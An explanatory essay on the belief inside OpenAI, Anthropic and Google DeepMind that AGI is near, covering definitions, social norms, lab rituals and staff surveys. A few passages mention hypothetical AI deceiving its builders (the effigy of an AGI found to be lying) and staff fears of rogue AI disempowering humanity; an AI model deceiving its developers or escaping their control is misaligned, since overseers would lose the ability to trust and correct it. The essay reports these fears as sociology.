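# The shared belief inside AI labs that AGI is near

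## What the belief is and what could explain it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Many employees of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, expect it within a few years. At OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led staff in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quotes The Atlantic's account of the chant.

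Outsiders have read Sutskever's conviction in opposite ways. Fortune (2024) reported that "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain among people who follow AI after he reportedly led the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Roberts saw in Sutskever "a penchant for cult-like behavior". The insiders, meaning current and former lab employees, may know something the public does not, or they may have talked themselves into a faith. Both "AGI" and the statement that a lab believes in it have several meanings, which need to be separated before choosing between these explanations.

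### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the labs. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used it in 1997 in an article on military automation, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. "Artificial intelligence" by then covered spam filters and chess programs, so Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, traces this history.

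OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify which humans AGI must outperform, and it does not exclude physical work, so read literally it might require robots that can lay bricks and change dressings. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

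Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the word and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His description, which Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, has several parts:

- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It can use every tool available to a person working remotely, and it uses them better than the most capable humans.
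- It works alone for hours, days or weeks on a task and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

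The strictest test of breadth comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The organizers asked when most panelists would agree that such a system exists, so the answers include the time experts take to recognize it.

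Amodei sets a higher bar for peak ability, while LEAP's test covers a wider range of tasks. A system could design new drugs at Nobel level and still fail LEAP's test because it prepares tax returns badly or costs too much to run. Another could pass LEAP's test without ever reaching the level of a Nobel laureate in anything.

Two engineers can agree on every technical forecast and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently. Suppose both expect AI to outperform people by the end of 2028 at the work that earns 60 percent of all wages, but to trail good professionals in a handful of desk jobs until 2045. The engineer who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter says AGI is two years away, and the engineer who uses LEAP's test says it is nineteen years away.

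Two senior people at Google differ on whether AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president there, argued in 2023 with the computer scientist Peter Norvig that language models had already brought AGI, and he still held that view when interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he put it two to three years off.

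OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed that measurement does little to settle disagreements about AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard setup and 99.9 percent under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80 percent. People on both sides can accept all of these figures. When pressed on whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's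 AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

A timeline, meaning a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, is of little use to a reader unless the person also defines AGI. It is more informative if the person gives probabilities for a range of dates, since "AGI by 2028" can mean a 20 percent chance or near certainty.

### The three labs

Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded **OpenAI** in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, and some of them left after disputes over its turn toward profit, according to the news site index.vn. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats that mission but discusses AGI much less than OpenAI's charter did.

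Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The essayist Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, recalls wondering at the time whether "the elves have left Middle Earth". Anthropic's stated mission is to see the world safely through the transition to transformative AI. Its founders thus still expected very powerful AI after leaving OpenAI, and they built a second company around that expectation.

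**Google DeepMind.** Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain research team in 2023. Hassabis has long described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He repeated this in the interview that the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 covered in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

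### Belief, common knowledge, norm and strategy

"The lab believes AGI is near" can mean four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Calling the belief "shared" can mean that many employees each hold it. A confidential survey could establish this even if no two of them had ever discussed the belief.

A shared belief can mean one that everyone in a group knows the others hold, and knows that the others know. Game theorists call this common knowledge. A chant produces it quickly because everyone in the room hears everyone else, whereas people who answer a private questionnaire still have to guess what the others think. Once a group has common knowledge of the belief that AGI is near, a manager can say "when we have AGI" without anyone asking for the argument behind it.

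It can also mean that staff follow a norm of speaking as if AGI were near. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists in a group when enough members know a rule and prefer to follow it under two conditions. They expect enough others to follow it, and they think enough others expect them to follow it too, perhaps with disapproval for those who don't. She calls the first expectation empirical and the second normative. People carry umbrellas in the rain without either, because each wants to stay dry. They adopt local jargon mostly because of the empirical expectation, since it is easier to talk as their colleagues do, while queueing depends on both.

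An engineer who tells a meeting that a five-year project is pointless because AGI will arrive first may believe it, may be repeating the way people talk at the office, or may expect colleagues to think less of anyone who plans for 2035. Bicchieri's account suggests testing this by changing her expectations about her colleagues and watching what she does. If she learned from an anonymous poll that half of them privately expect AGI after 2040, and she then began to defend long projects, a norm had been governing what she said. Such a norm can survive in a group where most members have doubts, as long as each assumes the others mean what they say, a situation psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

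Finally, a company can build its strategy on the belief. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so OpenAI has to estimate timelines to keep the promise. Altman attributes OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in future universal prosperity. OpenAI has also written that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years, and that its alignment researchers will need such systems to keep up. Employees who doubt that AGI is near still work to carry out such a strategy.

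People can also hold the belief without chanting about it. Amodei has published some of the shortest timelines of any chief executive, yet he writes that it is dangerous to "view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". The party at OpenAI is decent evidence of common knowledge, and perhaps of a norm, but weak evidence of how likely any one person in the room thought near-term AGI was.

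### Four explanations

Insiders tend to explain the belief by pointing to private evidence. They work with models months before release and see which experiments succeed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei rested part of his case on public trends, but he added that from within Anthropic, looking at the models due in the next few months, "I can feel the pace of progress". Insiders do have evidence that outsiders lack. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, the proposed proof came from an internal model stronger than the one it had just released. This gap may also widen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at labs, universities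 and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

Selection works through hiring and resignation. A person who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to join a company founded to build it, and someone who comes to think so after joining has a reason to leave. Selection alone could fill a lab with people who expect AGI soon, even if nobody there learned anything new about AGI or changed their mind.

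Talking with colleagues can strengthen the belief after people join a lab. Like-minded people tend to hold more extreme views after discussing them, which psychologists call group polarization. Correlation neglect, the failure to account for opinions sharing a source, can add to this effect. For example, an employee might hear the same opinion from ten colleagues and count it as ten separate pieces of evidence, even though all ten based it on the same demonstration.

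People at AI labs have ideological and financial motives for believing that AGI is near. The belief gives their daily work an enormous purpose and raises the value of their company's shares. Introducing an interview with the journalist Karen Hao, Big Think described OpenAI's mission as a story that serves to "animate employees, attract investors, and silence alarmed members of the general public", even if it reflects genuine fear. People can sincerely hold a belief that they also profit from.

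These explanations lead to different expectations about three things that outsiders can observe.

| Explanation | Accuracy of insiders' forecasts | Views of people who leave | Response to a failed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Better than those of well-informed outsiders, above all over the next few months | They keep the belief, but their advantage fades as their information ages | Insiders revise promptly, toward later or earlier dates as the evidence requires |
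| Selection | No better than those of outsiders who already shared their outlook | Doubters leave, so leavers have longer timelines; people who quit for other reasons resemble those who stay | Individuals barely move; the average shifts as the disappointed go and new believers arrive |
| Group discussion | Too confident, with ranges that are too narrow | They drift toward the views of their new colleagues | Insiders revise late and together, once respected colleagues do |
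| Ideology or self-interest | Wrong in the direction that suits the cause or the company | Ideology travels with the leaver; self-interested belief weakens once the job and shares are gone | Insiders move the date or the definition and keep the conviction |

The table omits the gap between insiders and outsiders because all four explanations predict it. Field and colleagues found academics more skeptical than lab researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Better information, hiring, conversations with colleagues and stock options would each produce that difference.

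If AI advances quickly, a lab that hired only people with short timelines will seem prescient whether or not its staff had private evidence. A fair test would compare their forecasts with those of outsiders who held equally short timelines but had no access to unreleased models. Access also varies within a lab, so if private evidence explains much of the staff's accuracy, the people who watch training runs should forecast better than their colleagues in sales.

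Departures also need to be interpreted carefully, because a person can lose faith in an employer and still believe AGI is near. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he said he was confident that it would build AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, resigned after losing confidence in the company and later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Neither case fits the idea that people hold the belief only while a lab is paying them. Private evidence, selection in hiring and ideology could each explain both cases.

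Failed forecasts are the most direct test of the ideological explanation. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, an opinion piece on Altman's removal, argues that believers double down when challenged. A loose definition of AGI makes that easy, since forecasters can claim on the predicted date that AGI has been achieved. But insiders also sometimes change a definition because a model has exposed a flaw in it, so a critic needs to show which happened.

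All four explanations can hold at once, even for a single person. A researcher may join Anthropic because she already expects AGI, then see an unreleased model that impresses her, take her colleagues' excitement about the same model as further confirmation, and own shares that will make her rich if AGI arrives soon. Even if all four contributed to her belief, it could still be true, and finding out would require examining the technology.

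## How the labs express and teach the belief

Most of the famous stories about ritual at an AI lab concern OpenAI, and most of those come from the journalist Karen Hao. She spent three days at the company's office for an article that MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. In November 2023 she and Charlie Warzel wrote "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" for The Atlantic, and for her book *Empire of AI* (2025) she interviewed about 90 current and former employees. Her research for the book also informed the Atlantic article, according to Willison's blog post of the same name. The many accounts of the chant, the effigy and the bunker may therefore all rest on Hao's interviews alone, so it helps to know how many people told her each story.

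### OpenAI

OpenAI published its charter in 2018. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) relays Hao's description of the charter as "so sacred" that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to it. Hao also described Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, reciting it "like scripture". Her article quoted the company's expectations for each pay level, which required lower-level staff to understand and internalize the charter and the most senior staff to hold their colleagues to it.

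Those written expectations are solid evidence. But "sacred" and "scripture" are Hao's own comparisons. Brockman was also explaining the company to a reporter, and most executives rely on the mission statement when they do that.

The word "scripture" also overstates how much employees could learn from the charter about when AGI would arrive. The charter calls the timeline uncertain, so an employee could have accepted all of it and still expected AGI in 2060. Staff also disagreed about what the term meant. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalls people joking in the early days that every employee would define AGI differently. The pay rule rewarded people for treating AGI as what the company existed to build, regardless of how they defined it or when they expected it.

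Sutskever supplied the sense that AGI was coming soon. Three employees who had worked with him told Hao and Warzel that "feel the AGI" was his constant refrain. He led employees in chanting it at a holiday party at the California Academy of Sciences, a museum in San Francisco, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employees liked the phrase enough to make it a reaction emoji in Slack, the company's messaging system. There is little reason to doubt that the chant happened, since it took place in front of a crowd of colleagues, but it is hard to know how seriously they meant it. At least one senior colleague came to use the phrase in earnest. When Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he publicly urged OpenAI's staff to learn to "feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work called for.

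Accounts of the effigy differ. In the Atlantic article, two people familiar with the event said that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden figure from a local artist for a leadership retreat in 2023. It represented an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue the goals people intend, and he set it on fire to symbolize OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. In *Empire of AI*, Hao places the scene around a fire pit at a lodge in the Sierra Nevada. In her account, the figure represents an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good but then discovered was lying, and Sutskever tells the scientists around him that their duty is to destroy it.

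Both versions include Sutskever, the wooden figure and the fire, but they differ on the lesson. The book's version is more interesting because its lesson is that the builders might be fooled by their own success. Hao reported both versions, so the book's is not independent confirmation. Some retellings turned this one fire into a habit of burning effigies, which neither of her accounts supports. The audience was small and senior, so new recruits did not learn the lesson directly from the burning.

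In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was explaining a plan to a group of new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. He replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which reprints an extract from Hao's account. He reasoned that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its core scientists in danger, and added that entering the bunker would be optional.

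The exact words come from one researcher who was in the room. Two other people told Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, so there is better evidence for the idea than for the conversation. That difference got lost as the story spread, and *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) attributes the remark about the bunker being optional to "people present at the time". It also reports that neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered a request for comment sent outside office hours.

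Sutskever was sure that AGI was coming, but he increasingly came to doubt that OpenAI would be the company to build it. According to people familiar with his thinking, by the middle of 2023 he was losing faith that OpenAI could keep up the technical progress needed to reach AGI, or handle the responsibility with Altman in charge.

He left in May 2024, the same month that the engineer Calvin French-Owen arrived. TechSpot reports that OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people when French-Owen joined to more than 3,000 a year later, when he had been there longer than roughly 70 percent of his colleagues. Most of the staff by then could only have known about the chant secondhand. In a blog post written after he left in June 2025, French-Owen compared early OpenAI to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He wrote that people's goals and views varied with how long they had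 been at the company, and that those who had been there longest were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good.

Fortune's *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) had earlier described the same division, between employees who had joined for the AGI mission and newer hires in product, sales and marketing. Gwern, writing from outside the company, had worried that OpenAI would become "just another place to work" as its early researchers left.

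The charter also lost authority. Its most demanding clause was the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI first. Notes by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, show that he pushed for that clause and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that as the deal closed he found out Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. The promise had thus become hard to keep months before Hao found that pay was tied to the charter. Insiders told The New Yorker that the charter no longer guides the company's behavior. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* notes that the principles OpenAI published in 2026 leave the promise out.

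OpenAI's 2026 principles mention AGI only twice by ChatAI's count, but this does not show that the belief itself has faded. The Fletcher School compared the mission statements in the company's tax filings, which have moved in the opposite direction. In the form for 2022, OpenAI's mission was to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that "safely benefits humanity". The form it filed in late 2025 added AGI and dropped "safely", making the mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Lawyers and communications staff choose such wording for many reasons, so it is poor evidence of what researchers say to one another informally.

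### Anthropic

Amodei says he spends a third or more of his working time on Anthropic's culture. The main part of this is an all-company talk called a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. He speaks for an hour, with a three- or four-page document, about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, and a large fraction of the company attends in person or by video. Between talks he answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts in a Slack channel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, took these details from a podcast interview with Amodei and says the talks happen every two weeks. Wired had earlier reported that they were monthly.

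Amodei described the talks himself, so there is little doubt that they exist. Their effect is less certain, because he is also the only source for it. He thinks Anthropic has done very well at "making everyone feel the mission" and at ensuring that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". That shared faith is close to common knowledge, but it concerns colleagues' motives rather than when AGI will arrive.

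Hiring serves the same end. Amodei says he can speak without a filter because "we try to hire people that we trust". On its application form, Anthropic asks candidates why they want to work there and says it values the answer highly. The question is a mild test of whether applicants can give a convincing reason for caring about the company's mission, and someone who expects AGI in 2045 could pass it. Candidates can also rehearse their answers, and outsiders don't know how often Anthropic rejects a strong engineer over a weak answer.

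In 2023, when Anthropic had 160 employees, it invited Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to spend several weeks at its headquarters before the release of Claude 2. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) found that "dread was a dominant theme". One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep because they were worried about AI. Another estimated a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* was popular among employees.

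The comparison with the atomic bomb is partly a moral one, about scientists' responsibility for what they make, but it also implies a forecast. Oppenheimer is remembered for a weapon that worked, so an engineer who compares herself to him is assuming that her machine will work too, and that it will matter as much as the bomb did.

Roose heard all this first-hand and from several people, which makes his report stronger than most stories about OpenAI. However, he was Anthropic's guest, and he noticed that the staff seemed keen to scare him. His account is less gloomy than its reputation. Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, told Roose he was "not too concerned", and Roose came to think that many employees felt similarly, worrying obsessively about controlling powerful AI but believing the problem could be solved. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said nobody had set out to create a mood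 of dread. He said people arrived skeptical of long-term dangers and changed their minds when they saw how fast the models improved.

By 2026 Anthropic had about 2,500 employees, and Amodei was discouraging the tone that Roose had recorded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he told readers to avoid "doomerism" and called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He also wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. The pledges are better evidence that the founders want colleagues and the public to trust their motives than that they believe AGI is near, because the founders of any successful company could expect to be very rich.

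Gideon Lewis-Kraus found hardly any company symbols when he first visited Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in May 2025. The building had no sign outside, and new employees learned of a near-total ban on clothing and other goods with the company's name. *What Is Claude?* describes this precaution as probably warranted, because people lurked near the building with telephoto lenses. Staff gossiped about Claude the way people at other technology companies gossip about executives. Small screens by the elevators showed Claude playing an old Pokémon game. At first it could not get out of the opening town, but by late spring it had reached a city much further on.

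In the lunchroom, Claude ran a small shop from a fridge with a tablet on top. It asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist, fell for discount codes that employees had made up, and lost 17 percent of its net worth in one day by selling tungsten cubes too cheaply. Employees who walked past the screens and the fridge every day saw the model's failures as well as its abilities. Unlike a chant, the shop could provide evidence against the belief that AGI is near, and for a while it did.

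### Google DeepMind

There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind. No well-known report describes a chant, a burned effigy or a pay scale based on a founding text there, and most of the evidence comes from the founders' public remarks.

DeepMind's mission of solving intelligence implies that success is a matter of time. Hassabis has said that in 2010 the founders thought of the company as a project of about twenty years, and by 2011 Legg was publishing forecasts centered on the late 2020s. Holding these views could damage a scientist's reputation at the time, and Legg has recalled that people who talked about general AI in those years seemed eccentric at best. Early recruits hardly needed to be taught what the founders believed, since joining them meant sharing some of the embarrassment.

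The most explicit internal message on record came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, not from the leaders of the company's AI lab. In February 2025 The New York Times reported on a memo he had sent to employees working on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. "The final race to A.G.I. is afoot", he wrote. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the sweet spot for productivity. A written memo is firmer evidence than a remembered remark, but it shows only what Brin wanted employees to think.

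DeepMind may hold similar ceremonies that the press hasn't reported. Hao interviewed scores of people from OpenAI, and Anthropic let two writers make long visits, but DeepMind belongs to a large public company that guards its communications. Still, a reporter would probably have heard by now about hundreds of people chanting at a party. It seems more likely than not that DeepMind's staff express the belief in ordinary ways, through the mission statement, the founders' interviews and the choice of projects.

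### What the practices do

The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies work by creating common knowledge. This knowledge helps people coordinate, because each person can act on a shared message without first finding out whether the others will.

A belief can become public in this way even if nobody holds it. Suppose twelve engineers at a party each privately doubt that AGI will arrive before 2035. Each would say so if she thought at least three of the others agreed, and at the start of the evening each guesses that four or five do. Then the chief scientist starts a chant, and all twelve join in because they are at a party and he is watching them. Each now sees eleven colleagues who seem convinced, lowers her guess to one or two, and decides to keep quiet. They have learned nothing new about AI, but none of them will now voice a doubt that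 any of them might have voiced before the chant.

Other practices discourage doubt more directly. At OpenAI in 2020, an employee who seemed indifferent to the charter risked a lower salary. An engineer on Gemini who objected to a 60-hour week would have had to argue that the race was less urgent than Google's co-founder thought, or admit that she did not much care about winning it. Anthropic's emphasis on shared motives can discourage doubt more subtly, because when employees trust that everyone is there for the mission, a colleague who thinks the mission rests on a bad forecast can seem to have come for the money.

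Amodei's question sessions may work against this by giving doubters a place to speak. That depends on how the first person to ask a hostile question is treated. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's bluntness to the "radical transparency" that Ray Dalio promoted at the investment firm Bridgewater, and notes that some critics of that approach think it can make employees more guarded.

Newcomers learn the belief mostly from what their colleagues take for granted. When Sutskever said "Once we all get into the bunker", he presupposed that OpenAI would build AGI, and the researcher who interrupted asked about the bunker rather than AGI. To challenge the premise, the researcher would have had to stop the meeting and reopen a question that the most senior scientist in the room treated as closed. After a few months of hearing such remarks, a recruit can learn to plan around AGI without anyone having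 made the case for it. Staff learn the same belief more openly from OpenAI's yearly vote on when AGI would arrive, because they have to name a date.

Recruits also watch what believers are willing to give up. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people adopt beliefs more readily from others who act in ways that would be against their interests if they did not hold those beliefs. He called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. Sutskever shifted half of his time from making models more capable to making them safe, which would have persuaded a young researcher more than a slogan. The pledges by Anthropic's founders may have a similar effect, though they are evidence only of the founders' sincerity.

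Much of this teaching also happens outside the office, and someone who had spent two years at AI parties and conferences would learn little new from an all-company talk. In the San Francisco Bay Area's AI social scene, people start conversations by asking "What are your timelines?" or "What's your p(doom)?" (your estimate of the probability of catastrophe). Some of Roose's interviewees wore clothing from effective altruism conferences to work and spoke in the jargon of that movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

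### How much of it was a joke

These practices may seem unremarkable to anyone who has worked at a start-up. Sales teams ring bells when they close a deal, and engineers have written the shortcuts in their code on slips of paper and burned them. Many people in San Francisco technology companies have been to Burning Man, a desert festival that ends with the burning of a huge wooden figure, so a wooden effigy at a retreat might be a local reference that everyone present understood at once. Executives in all kinds of companies recite mission statements and address the whole staff. Some supermarket managers lead a cheer before the doors open, and people don't usually take this as a sign that the employees have joined a sect.

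This reading fits the chant well. The slogan is funny, and the chant took place at a holiday party, weeks after the company had released an unexpectedly popular product. People who make an emoji of their chief scientist's catchphrase may be teasing him as much as agreeing with him. The reading also fits the effigy fairly well, since a commissioned prop and a speech by a fire are theater, which educated adults can enjoy without losing their judgment. The assurance that nobody would have to go into the bunker also sounds like a joke.

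The rest of the record is harder to explain as joking. The companies' pay decisions were serious, and so was Leike's resignation. Two people besides the witness remembered Sutskever bringing up the bunker often, and he gave a practical security reason for it. The Anthropic employee who lay awake was not performing for an audience. Even the jokes are evidence of the belief, because a quip about the bunker makes sense only to listeners who already assume AGI will arrive. Staff who burn a wooden figure of a deceitful AI may have to explain that they are joking, which staff at an accounting software company would not have to do if they held a similar ritual.

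The differences between the labs suggest that ceremony matters less to the belief than its fame implies. Reporters have found the most ceremony at OpenAI, mostly around Sutskever. Anthropic teaches the belief more deliberately, through long documents, a stress on motives and constant exposure to the company's own model. Google DeepMind has a mission statement and two founders who have held much the same expectation for over fifteen years. In the autumn of 2026, after Sutskever had left OpenAI, Brockman thought AGI had arrived and DeepMind's Hassabis thought it was two to three years away. If the belief depended on chants and effigies, it should have weakened at OpenAI by then and never taken firm hold at DeepMind. However, both men have companies to promote, and thousands of their employees have never said publicly what they expect.

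## How widely the belief is held

Some AI lab employees have answered surveys or given anonymous interviews. The samples are small, and the organizers asked different questions over six years. Even so, the answers make it unlikely that everyone at a frontier lab expects AGI within a few years.

### Early staff polls

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that half of OpenAI's staff bet in a yearly vote that AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely.

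The other half did not think AGI was likely by 2035, even though they had joined a company founded to build it. In 2020, people working on AGI did not necessarily expect it soon, even at the lab best known for that belief.

The result is hard to interpret beyond that. Half the employees might have been sure of AGI by 2035, or might have thought it slightly more likely than not. The other half might have named 2037 or 2120. They may also have been voting on different things, given the office joke that every employee would define AGI differently. People also answer less carefully in a game among colleagues than when money or reputation is at stake.

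Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, polled its staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses, 18 of which included a date for AGI (Conjecture, 2023). The company used the definition of AGI from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and requested a best guess and a range of years. Most best guesses were 2030 or 2035, and none was later. The ranges varied much more. The year by which respondents were 75 percent sure AGI would exist was typically 2039, but answers ran from 2029 to 2300.

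These people were unusually worried about AI. Their median estimate was a 70 percent chance that humans would lose control of AI and die out or be permanently disempowered as a result. Yet at least one of them thought AGI might take centuries.

Metaculus users were predicting 2031 at the time, and Conjecture warned that this figure had probably influenced its staff. Five people skipped the poll question, one of them because they rejected its premise. If the other four were also skeptics, the published dates are too early. Conjecture was not a frontier lab, so the poll is better evidence about the wider AI safety community than about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

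### Lab researchers and academics

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers more recently, including some at the labs. In August and September 2025 they invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, a group that in this study also included Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five worked at nonprofits, a start-up and other technology companies.

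The interviewers asked about AI that does AI research, not about when AGI will arrive. The questions are related, because AI that can improve AI might soon produce AGI. But a researcher could expect automated machine learning research by 2028 and still think that AI will be a poor lawyer or nurse for decades.

Most of the lab researchers interviewed thought a clear path to automated AI research already exists, and expected steady improvements to be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Former lab researchers had mixed views, while interviewees from nonprofits and other companies mostly saw major obstacles.

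Where people worked did not fully predict their opinions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with the kind of idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can recognize such ideas in advance. A researcher at a frontier company objected to the "all or nothing" way people discuss self-improving AI and expected the change to be gradual.

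Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself repeatedly, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed more about how soon and how suddenly this self-improvement would happen than about whether it could.

Some of the gap between labs and universities may come from what people feel free to say. A professor described skepticism as "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers at the labs face the opposite pressure. All the lab researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discuss AI improving itself, and that these conversations are encouraged. A survey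 could therefore exaggerate both belief at the labs and doubt at the universities.

One lab researcher said in passing that such discussions take place "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI". This is only one person's remark, but it is the study's most direct evidence that the labs employ doubters. It also fits the idea of a norm, since the doubters apparently join in.

Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects. They found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal connections and recommendations, and they deliberately included contrarians, so the sample was not random. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and no second reader checked his judgment. For the charts comparing labs with universities, the team used Claude to sort the interviewees into categories.

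Seven people are also too few to represent thousands. Even if the seven had been a random sample of lab researchers and had all given the same answer, the share of researchers who agreed could be as low as 59 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### Forecasts for 2030

A much larger survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, contacted 4,866 experts, and their final sample included 27 AI industry professionals. They described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

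- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

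An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, even if nobody was using it. Each respondent estimated how likely a future panel of experts was to pick each scenario as the best match for the real world in 2030. The table gives the average answers, including those of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Group | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
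|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy professionals | 52 | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

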